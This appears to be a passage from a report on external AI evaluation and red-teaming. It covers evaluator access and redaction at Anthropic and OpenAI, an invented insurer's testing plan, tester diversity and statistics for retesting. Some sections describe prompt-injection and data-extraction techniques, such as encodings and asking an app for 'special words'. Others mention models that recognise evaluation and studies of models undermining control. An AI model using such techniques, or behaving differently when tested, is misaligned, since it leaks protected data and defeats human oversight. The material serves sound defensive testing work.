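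#### Redaction and the right to publish

A company may want to correct mistakes in a report, delay it until engineers have repaired a fault, redact parts of it, or block its publication. Contracts often use the word "review" for all of these powers, though some are much stronger than others. OpenAI's 2025 terms required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI said this was to protect secrets and check facts, and several assessors did publish reports, but the excerpts don't limit refusals to those grounds.

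A fairer contract would give the company a fixed number of days to correct factual errors and remove items on a list agreed in advance. Testers should be free to say that the company removed something and whether it affected their conclusions. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a report is complete or missing its most damaging findings.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

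In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), gives more of the terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these conditions with METR's at Anthropic.

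| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, under a pledge of ongoing access | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors; Anthropic encourages its employees to share information | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
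| Pay | None for an assessment from August to October 2026, apart from free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What the company may remove | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged documents and model designs | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may publish no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
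| What testers may say about it | What the redactions were like, and whether they were justified | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement does not fulfill the promise. The pilot may be a first step, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

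The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, Transluce might find one and be unable to tell the public. The full report would still go to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and hear disputes over access or redactions.

In a longer pilot, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, during training, testing and internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of this work essential. That right is an improvement on the clause in the 2025 excerpt that made the agreement's own terms secret.

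These disclosures would be easier to compare if every evaluator used the same headings. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. But an evaluator could report on every AEF-1 condition and still have far less than the employee-like access Altman promised.

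#### Whether METR is independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

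METR has strong financial independence from Anthropic. It took no fee for its recent assessment, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It now also has unusually good information. Its independence is weaker on appointment, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Anthropic likens the scheme to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those inspectors. METR could embarrass Anthropic by publicising an expulsion, but that is a weaker sanction than a regulator can impose.

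### What access let METR conclude

METR's recent work for Anthropic shows that access to a private document can make a large difference to an outside review. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report claiming that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and the embedded arrangement did not yet apply. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

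The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave little credit to its safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with this extra access, they were judging evidence that Anthropic had selected, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

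METR had much closer access to Anthropic for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

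A threshold may depend on that difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's findings, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explains that the information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White accepts that withholding it "makes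 it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a trusted evaluator's verdict may not be enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator has no agreed standard to audit against. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot improve the methods or notice a mistake. Some secrecy is clearly right, since nobody should publish a recipe for a biological weapon, but the case for keeping commercial secrets is weaker. A company could at least show them to a legislature or regulator in confidence.

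### The legal duty in the European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods. As part of this evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

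The Act lets a provider use its own staff for these tests. A voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, with "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what access is appropriate, so the contract terms still matter.

The duty falls on the company that provides the model, so it would not apply to the insurer. The supplier's tests would cover systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The insurer could not use them to answer its own question, because a model could pass them all and still misread a discharge letter.

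### A one-page plan for the insurer

The red team tests the claims system during the second of its three months of recommending approvals only. All figures are invented.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the system recommend refusing care that a nurse would approve, and would the employee reading the claim notice? The answer decides whether refusals start in month four. |
| Threat model | A patient with a real need and unusual paperwork loses home visits. Second priority: a care agency gets paid for visits it never made. |
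| Version | The version due to go live in month four, with all safeguards on. Testers repeat some cases with the insurer's own blocks off. |
| Access | A separate copy of the system, the screen that staff use, old claims without names, and the supplier's test results. Testers cannot touch live claims. |
| Time | Five testers work 12 days each over four weeks. Of the 60 days, 13 go to 600 random claims, 35 to the threat model and 12 to anything the plan has missed. The report is due in the middle of month three, which leaves two weeks for repairs. |
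| Instructions | A two-page briefing covers the system, its safeguards and the priorities. Testers phone the board's chair at once about any fault that may already be affecting patients. |
| Findings | Testers complete one form per fault, with the claim, the system's output, the version, who could be harmed, the severity and the reasons for that rating. |
| Pay | Each tester gets $1,000 a day whatever the result. The $60,000 comes from the review board's budget, so the claims department is not the client. |
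| Confidentiality | Patients' details stay secret permanently, and unrepaired faults for up to 90 days. The contract itself is public. |
| Legal protection | The insurer, the supplier and the data-centre company promise in writing not to sue or cut off testers who keep to the plan. |
| Publication | The board gets the full report. The insurer has 15 working days to correct facts and remove confidential items listed in the contract. Testers may then publish, and may say whether the removals affected their conclusions. |

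The supplier will probably object to the last two rows, since it gains little from a public report on its faults. The insurer will have the most leverage before it signs the purchase contract, so it should negotiate testing rights then. The review board has $100,000 a year for experts and tests, so it could not afford a second campaign of this size if the supplier changed the model within the same year.

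## Choosing the red team: what varied expertise and background add

The insurer's one-page plan funds 60 days of testing but does not specify who the testers are. Their backgrounds affect which problems they find. A security engineer may see how to forge a home-care claim, while a nurse reading the same claim sees that the patient cannot get to the bathroom alone.

### Kinds of diversity and the faults they can reveal

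Companies often promise a "diverse" red team without saying how its members will differ. At least five differences between testers matter, and the examples below illustrate them using the invented insurer.

| Difference | Faults it could reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | Answers that look reasonable but are wrong by the standards of a field | The system reads "independent with a walking frame" as "independent" and recommends refusing help with washing. |
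| Language | Safeguards or accuracy that hold in one language and fail in another | The system ignores a discharge letter written in Spanish. |
| Region | Wrong assumptions about local places, services and customs | The system counts a daughter 40 miles away as available help, although no bus runs there. |
| Demographic group | Stereotypes and slights that outsiders overlook | The system assumes that a wife will nurse her husband, but not the reverse. |
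| Experience of the harm | What a mistake does to someone, and how people behave under strain | Patients who are ashamed of needing help understate their needs on the form. |

One kind of diversity on a red team cannot replace another. An engineer who speaks Spanish may not understand the abbreviations in a discharge letter, for example, and five nurses from different ethnic groups may all miss the same forged invoice.

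Professional knowledge has the most obvious value. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which medical professionals testing healthcare AI found critical risks that technical teams had overlooked. OpenAI asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could design biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect such knowledge to matter more as models improve, because testers will need more of it to judge whether a sophisticated answer is dangerous. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests that members of the public may also help by finding "off-label" uses of a system that experts do not anticipate.

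### Why adding testers is not enough

Suppose the claims system has ten faults that any competent tester could find, and four more that appear only in Spanish documents. Each tester has a 30% chance of finding any fault they can see. (These figures are invented too.) Five testers who read only English will find an average of 8.3 of the first ten faults, since the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Five more such testers raise the average to 9.7, a gain of 1.4 faults, but no number of them will find the four faults in Spanish documents.

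If the insurer instead adds one person who reads both languages, that person finds, on average, 0.5 more faults among the first ten and 1.2 more among the Spanish ones. That total of 1.7 is more than five extra English speakers would add.

In practice, an English speaker's chance of finding a fault in how the system handles Spanish is slightly above zero, because translation software can produce a Spanish letter for the test. But the letter would probably be in standard Spanish, without the abbreviations and regional words a real clinic uses. The tester would also first have to suspect that language mattered.

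*Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating a red-teaming exercise does not necessarily widen coverage if the company assembles each team in the same way. It describes a common pattern in which crowd workers test the easiest vulnerabilities and the experts come mostly from universities and AI companies.

A public red-teaming exercise was held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes tasks covering information integrity, privacy and harm to society. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers,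 argued in ITPro Today that public exercises capture more varied perspectives than a typical professional red team.

The tasks that testers are given also shape what they test. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted 3,883 of the DEF CON conversations, along with conversations from other exercises, into 20 themes. Three themes accounted for 43% of the DEF CON sample: the models' training, passwords and account security, and personal or financial data. Only 4% of the DEF CON conversations were about medicine or wellness. In the researchers' own exercise, which had a tenth as many testers, the share was 14% because the instructions asked for medical tests. Their exercise was not broader overall, since its top three themes made up 56% of its sample.

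### Testing in several languages

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has organised two exercises that show what local knowledge can add. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models for cultural bias. They posed as ordinary users and worked in English and a regional language.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a tester who asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to give them suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester flagged this as repeating racial stereotypes about vice, which someone from another country might have missed. The experts also changed the list of biases to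 look for. Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants explained that age prejudice in their country tends to favour the old.

Trained reviewers upheld 67.2% of the bias flags that testers raised on answers in regional languages, compared with 49.2% in English. These percentages cover only flagged answers, so they are not failure rates. IMDA's associates reviewed the English answers, while an annotator from each country reviewed the regional ones, so part of the gap may come from the difference in reviewers. IMDA treats the results as indicative.

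In December 2024, 308 people took part in an online version over 12 days. Reviewers upheld 61% of their reports, compared with 60% of the invited experts' reports. The experts averaged about 30 upheld reports each in half a day, while the online testers averaged six. This is a poor measure of ability because online testers could come and go as they liked, but it suggests that a company cannot simply replace ten committed experts with ten online volunteers.

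IMDA's second exercise, in January 2026, allows a cleaner comparison. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make seven simulated apps reveal hidden data, and the first to succeed earned the highest scores. The same people attacked versions of the same apps in English and in a regional language, and it is easy to tell whether an app has revealed a hidden password. Practice in one language may still have helped them in the other.

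According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), attacks that used unusual characters or encodings succeeded in 52.5% of attempts in regional languages and 21.6% in English. Appeals to authority or social norms succeeded more often in English (37.6%) than in regional languages (26.3%). The safer language therefore depended on the type of attack, so a company has to test each type.

The red team also has to test each language. Vietnamese testers found a weakness that let them finish the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but the same approach did not work as well in other regional languages, such as Malay. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get data out of an app in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the app revealed its data at once when asked whether it knew any "special words". This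 is only one case, but an English-speaking team might well have reported that the app was fairly hard to break.

### Matching testers to the people affected

It is less clear that testers should belong to the group a system might harm. The STAR study is the most direct test. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States attacked a model in 8,360 conversations, and 286 people, many of them also attackers, rated whether its answers broke a rule. When the aim was to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, the researchers assigned about half of the attacks to members of that group and the rest to outsiders.

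Members of the targeted group got the model to break the intended rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that could easily be chance. When rating conversations, members considered a rule broken in 45% of them, and other raters in 39%. (The paper's text gives 30% for the other raters, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) This difference in ratings was statistically clear only for hate speech. Members were more likely than other raters to object when the model referred to their group indirectly or used a flattering stereotype.

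A company with few places to fill might therefore give priority to affected people as judges. But STAR may understate what they can add as attackers, because its instructions told each tester which rule to attack, which group to target and how hard to push. If background mainly affects which attacks people think of trying, those instructions removed much of its influence.

Even a judge whose background suits the task offers only one person's view. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of the 104 who worked carefully. People disagreed within demographic groups as well as between them. Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and white raters did by two others. For a second set of 990 conversations, the researchers used 173 raters in the United States and India.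 They treated demographic labels as rough stand-ins for social experience, which is hard to measure directly.

Most rating projects use only three to five people per conversation. If 30% of a population would call an answer unsafe, a random panel of three has a 34% chance of including nobody who thinks so. In STAR, raters gave reasons for their ratings. If two ratings were far apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

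More recent studies have not settled whether red teams with different backgrounds find different faults. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many employers regard as inferior to people from universities in Seoul. In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts to get a model to express that prejudice, and judged 52 successful. Many participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, asked a model to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend. An outsider might never have thought of that scene, but the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show that the participants found more faults than outsiders would have.

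In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker make 22,500 attempts on five models, changing only its instructions. Instructions with examples led to more successful attacks, and those that explicitly defined the harm led to fewer. If human testers respond similarly, a company that changes its red team and its briefing together will not know which change produced the new findings. The study held the attacker's expertise fixed, so it did not test the effect of team composition.

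There is good evidence that the languages a red team speaks matter, some evidence that people affected by a system judge certain harms differently, and little direct evidence that they are better at attacking it. A company could gather better evidence by giving two teams with different backgrounds the same system, briefing and hours, and counting the faults that only one team found.

### Recruiting, training and paying testers

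A company that recruits through its own contacts will mostly get people like its staff. IMDA avoided this by asking an institution in each country to nominate testers, but those institutions could also draw on their own contacts. The University of Tokyo (2024) reports that Japan's six participants in 2024 came from two universities, a national centre for language-model research, the country's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association. They brought another language and culture, but probably not the experience of someone who struggles with official forms.

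Kim and colleagues advertised on websites for professionals and students, and chose their 20 participants from 117 volunteers. STAR set targets for gender and ethnicity but could not recruit enough non-binary people or Asian and Hispanic men. A company should publish such gaps, because readers will otherwise assume that a red team described as "diverse" has none.

Microsoft now recruits through the External Red Team Alliance, which it announced in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that no single internal team has all the necessary languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills. The company has made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests directly.

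The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft does not steer the research towards its products or ask for particular results. This protects the labs' independence, but Microsoft therefore cannot rely on them to test a given product and must use the specialists for that. Microsoft did not explain in its announcement how it will choose or pay the specialists. It has not yet reported findings either, so the alliance so far shows mainly what the company thinks its own red team lacks.

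People who know a culture or an illness may never have tested software, so they need training. IMDA let testers practise on the platform and showed them good and bad prompts. Kim and colleagues gave a 20-minute introduction and some optional templates. They took the example prompts from unrelated subjects to avoid steering the participants, though the participants would have preferred examples closer to their experience. A reasonable compromise is to let testers explore first and show them more familiar examples later.

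STAR paid people for their time, at or above the local living wage, so nobody earned more by rushing. Attacking and rating took 3,236 hours, or about 23 minutes per conversation. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.

### Protecting testers from distress

Testing can hurt the people whose experience makes them useful. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study became much more distressed and their regard for their own group fell, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One felt their heart pounding and began to accept the insults instead of contesting them. Participants also said that protecting people like themselves gave them a sense of agency. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the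 distress came from belonging to the targeted group.

All this happened despite precautions. The researchers warned applicants about the material, screened them for signs of trauma and turned away seven. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched each session, and participants could stop at any time with full pay. Afterwards, participants had a break with a breathing exercise, talked about the experience and received information about free counselling.

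In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practitioners, one person described feeling slightly uncomfortable when a male colleague presented material about detecting pornography. A company can ask testers beforehand which material they would rather avoid and whom they would want to discuss such material with.

The insurer's testers will read about wounds, dementia and deaths. A carer whose mother lost her home visits may find a wrongly refused claim harder to read than an engineer would. The insurer therefore limits patients and carers to half-days, lets anyone skip a claim without giving a reason, and pays for a counsellor testers can call without telling the company.

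### Objections to a varied team

A tester can find a fault without representing anyone else. If a Spanish speaker shows that the system ignores Spanish letters, the fault exists whatever other Spanish speakers think. Critics of token representation argue that one person cannot speak for a group, and the DICES results support them. Their objection is much stronger when the question is whether an answer is offensive or a risk is acceptable. In those cases, a company should ask several people from the group and report how they disagreed.

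Another complaint is that companies consult people without giving them any control over decisions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) cites research that found user participation tends to be extractive for this reason. Better recruitment does not fix this. The insurer partly addresses it by letting its testers publish their findings and having them report to a review board on which a patient or family carer has a vote, although the directors can overrule that board.

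Public exercises also raise the problem of unpaid labour. At the DEF CON contest, thousands of people tested eight developers' models, and the winners were offered a graphics card. Many hackers presumably enjoyed it, and a voluntary contest for hobbyists seems fair, but asking a sick person to relive a refused claim without pay does not. The insurer pays patients the same $1,000 a day as engineers, and first checks whether the money would reduce anyone's disability benefits.

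A varied team costs more to find, train and coordinate. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with less money may be unable to run such human testing at scale. A small company can reduce the cost by recruiting for two or three differences in expertise or background that matter for its product, instead of trying to represent everyone.

### The insurer's team of twelve

The insurer divides the plan's 60 days among twelve people instead of five. The total fees stay the same, but a half-day of training for the whole group costs $6,000 instead of $2,500. All figures are invented.

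| Seat | Days | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Home-care nurse from a city | 9 | Can judge whether a nurse would approve the care, which is the plan's main question |
| 2. Home-care nurse from a rural area | 9 | Knows how distance and scarce services change what a patient needs, and gives a second clinical opinion |
| 3. Family doctor | 3 | Writes the kind of hurried notes that the system has to read |
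| 4. Spanish medical interpreter | 5 | 450 claims a day include a Spanish document |
| 5. Vietnamese medical interpreter | 3 | 100 claims a day include a Vietnamese document, and good results in Spanish would not show that the system can read it |
| 6. Security engineer | 6 | Looks for forged forms and for instructions to the AI hidden in scanned documents |
| 7. Fraud investigator | 5 | Knows how care agencies bill for visits they never made |
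| 8. Former claims reviewer | 5 | Tests whether a busy employee would notice a wrong recommendation |
| 9. Statistician | 5 | Draws the random sample and estimates how common each fault is |
| 10. Former home-care patient | 3 | Knows what people leave off the form out of pride or exhaustion |
| 11. Carer of a relative with dementia | 3 | Has filled in forms for someone who insists that nothing is wrong |
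| 12. Adviser who helps patients appeal | 4 | Has seen hundreds of refusals, so relies less on one person's experience |

The two nurses spend 13 of their 18 days on the plan's 600 random claims. Each also rereads 30 of the other nurse's claims without seeing the first decision, and the doctor gives a third opinion where they disagree. If the nurses often disagree, the insurer should be wary of calling every mismatch between a nurse and the system an error.

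The insurer fills the twelve seats with men and women from several ethnic groups, but reserves none for a particular demographic group. It also looks for a former patient over 75, because most of its home-care patients are old. Someone hired as an interpreter or a fraud investigator has a clear job, so colleagues are less likely to treat them as a spokesperson for their group.

About 25 claims a day include a document in a language that none of the team's twelve members can read. The insurer could add an interpreter for each language, but some languages appear only once a month. Instead, it bars the system from recommending refusal of any of these claims and sends them to staff with a translator.

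## Running the tests and acting on the findings

Once the insurer has its twelve testers, the work is fairly routine. People test the system, record what happened, agree how serious each problem is, and make sure somebody fixes it. Companies can waste a good red team at any of these steps, most easily at the last two. All figures for the insurer are invented.

### Briefing, sessions and logs

The insurer's campaign starts with the half-day of training. Testers read the two-page briefing, and each logs the same practice fault to reveal differences in how they fill in the form. They work separately for the first two days, then compare findings for 15 minutes at the end of each day. From then on they may also pair up, for example when the security engineer needs a nurse to judge whether a forged claim looks plausible. Meeting sooner would avoid some duplication, but people who have just heard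 about one fault tend to look for more of the same.

Testers can also get too close to the people who built the system. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, one of whom said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

Besides a form for each fault, the insurer needs a log of every attempt, including those where nothing went wrong. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a failure rate. The log must also distinguish a correct answer from a test that never ran properly. In the first draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026), a study of 400 automated test runs, the researchers confused failures by the AI tester with overloads at the company supplying it, and they had to reclassify the runs.

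### Rating severity and settling disagreements

Microsoft rates faults with a "bug bar", a published list of fault types with a severity level for each. The insurer's scale has four levels.

| Rating | Meaning | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A patient could come to serious harm within days | The ethics board's chair hears the same day, and the function stays off until a retest succeeds |
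| High | A patient could lose care that the insurer should pay for | The insurer repairs or blocks the fault before refusals start |
| Medium | A claim takes longer or costs more, but nobody loses care | The insurer repairs the fault within 90 days |
| Low | Staff find it a nuisance | The claims department decides |

Raters record frequency and severity in separate columns. If they combined the two, a rare fault that could kill somebody might get the same "medium" rating as a common one that annoys people.

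The tester and a claims manager rate each fault without seeing each other's rating. If they disagree, the ethics board's medical ethicist decides within three working days, and the higher rating stands until then. Many disputes are about facts, such as whether an employee would notice the mistake, and a quick trial can settle them. Others arise because the company has no relevant rule. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, the company has to decide whether to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave.

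The department that owns the product should not make the final decision on how severe a finding is. A tester in *Organization Matters* recalled that on the fifth day of one exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team found a flaw in the basic design of a weather-forecasting system. The defenders had no way to fix it, and the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

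### Repair, retesting and the report

Each fault needs one named owner, a deadline, and a decision to repair it, restrict the system, or accept the risk. A company that cannot retrain a model it bought often has to restrict it, at least at first.

Someone other than the owner then runs the retest, using cases the owner has not seen, because the repair may work only on the examples in the report. The retest should also include ordinary cases, since a repair can do harm elsewhere. When Microsoft tested its MAI-Image-1 picture generator, it found that the model sometimes added children to scenes when nobody had asked for them. The company made its filters more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft accepted this because the possible harm to children was so serious.

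A finding is more useful if the company can easily test for it again. OpenAI took requests that testers had written for DALL-E 3, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and automatically checked whether the system refused the harmful ones or rewrote them safely. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes free software that reruns such tests whenever engineers change an AI agent, so they can see if the same fault returns.

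AI systems do not always respond in the same way, so RAMPART can run a test several times and require a minimum share of safe runs. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. With ten runs, a system that behaved unsafely one time in ten would pass that test 93% of the time. That threshold might be adequate for an agent that occasionally misfiles an email, but not for one that recommends refusing care.

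The report should go directly to whoever decides on the release, in this case the ethics board, and not through the claims department. It lists every open fault with its severity, any disagreement about the rating, the number of attempts, and what the team had no time to test. If executives want to launch despite an open critical fault, the dispute should go to the directors.

### How much a clean result proves

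The plan includes 600 random claims because testers need 598 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs in 1 in 200 tries on average. For any other failure rate p, the number of tries is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

If the true failure rate were 1%, testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tries. So 300 tries without a failure are compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 50 of the insurer's claims a day. Even 600 tries without a failure would be compatible with a rate of 0.5%, or 25 claims a day.

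Real tests are rarely independent, however. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of failure can vary widely from one request to another. Suppose the insurer's testers run 20 claims 30 times each, for 600 tries. If every run has a one-in-200 chance of going wrong, they will probably see the fault. But if the system always mishandles one claim in 200 and never the others, repeating the same claims doesn't help, and the testers have less than a 10% chance of finding the fault.

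Similar claims cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the 600 claims come from 30 hospitals, 20 from each, and results within a hospital have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the 600 claims provide about as much information as 207 independent ones. A clean result would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1.4%, or 72 claims a day.

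Testers also miss faults in what they read. If they notice only 70% of the wrong refusals they read, they need about 855 claims instead of 598. Running more tests won't help much if the system behaves differently under test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly learn to recognise when somebody is evaluating them.

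A low failure rate is less reassuring when the user can try again. If a dishonest care agency has a 1% chance of getting each false claim approved, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 claims.

Two failure rates are comparable only if testers made the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which researchers gave their own method 392 chances to succeed at each task but judged a rival method on a single answer. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. A company could wrongly conclude that a repair worked if it tested the old version of a system for three weeks and the repaired one for an afternoon.

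### One finding, from log entry to closed repair

The following fault came up in the second month of the insurer's approvals-only period. Day 1 is the first day of the campaign.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 | The rural home-care nurse logs fault 17. A claim describes a patient as "independent with a walking frame", and the system treats the patient as independent and recommends refusing help with washing. The nurse rates the fault high. |
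| 9 | A claims manager rates it medium, because an employee must read each claim before refusing it and would notice the mistake. The high rating stands for now. |
| 12 | The former claims reviewer shows the claim and the recommendation to 20 employees working at normal speed. Thirteen accept the refusal. The medical ethicist confirms the high rating. |
| 13 | The statistician finds similar wording in 240 of the 10,000 old claims from the original test. The system had recommended refusing 20 of these, nine of them wrongly. That would be four or five patients a day. An engineer becomes the fault's owner, with a deadline of day 40. |
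| 24 | The supplier cannot retrain the model in time. The engineer instead bars the system from recommending refusal when a claim contains any of 12 phrases. |
| 26 | The nurse tests the repair with 60 new wordings. The rule misses 11 of them, including "manages if someone steadies her". The fault stays open. |
| 37 | The engineer replaces the list with a broader rule that covers any claim mentioning a walking aid or a helper. About 30 more claims a day will go to staff without a recommendation. |
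| 40 | The nurse writes 60 more wordings and puts each into five different claims. The system recommends no refusals in 300 tries. A rerun of the 600 random claims reveals no new errors. |
| 42 | The compliance officer closes the fault. All 120 wordings join the tests that the insurer runs on every new version of the model. |
| 45 | The board receives the report, which includes the failed first repair. |

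The last retest is weaker evidence than 300 independent tries would be. If the wording determines whether the rule works, the nurse's 300 tries count as only 60, and up to 5% of wordings could still get past the rule. The insurer can close the fault anyway, because nurses will keep checking 50 random refusals every week after launch.

The plan's 60 days included no time for retesting, so the board pays the nurse for two extra days. Other companies should budget for retesting from the start, since a first repair often fails.

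### What software finds and what people find

Software can make thousands of attempts overnight and already outperforms people on some tasks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. In another 2025 study, the best AI models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on the difficult ones.

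These figures probably exaggerate a program's advantage over a good human tester. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that people in open competitions range from beginners to experts, so their average is a poor guide to what an expert can do. Each attempt also takes a person far more time than it takes a program. And a set challenge has a recognisable solution, but judging whether the insurer's system should have approved a bath aid requires a nurse.

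Automated testers have blind spots too. In the 400-run study, the most consistent AI model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but never used one type of approach. A company that tested only with that model could keep missing the same faults, however many times it repeated the test.

Eleven of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Some called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The tools have improved since the study appeared in 2025. One interviewee, however, had already used ChatGPT to turn a scarce piece of test material into many variants without losing quality, and the whole team adopted the method.

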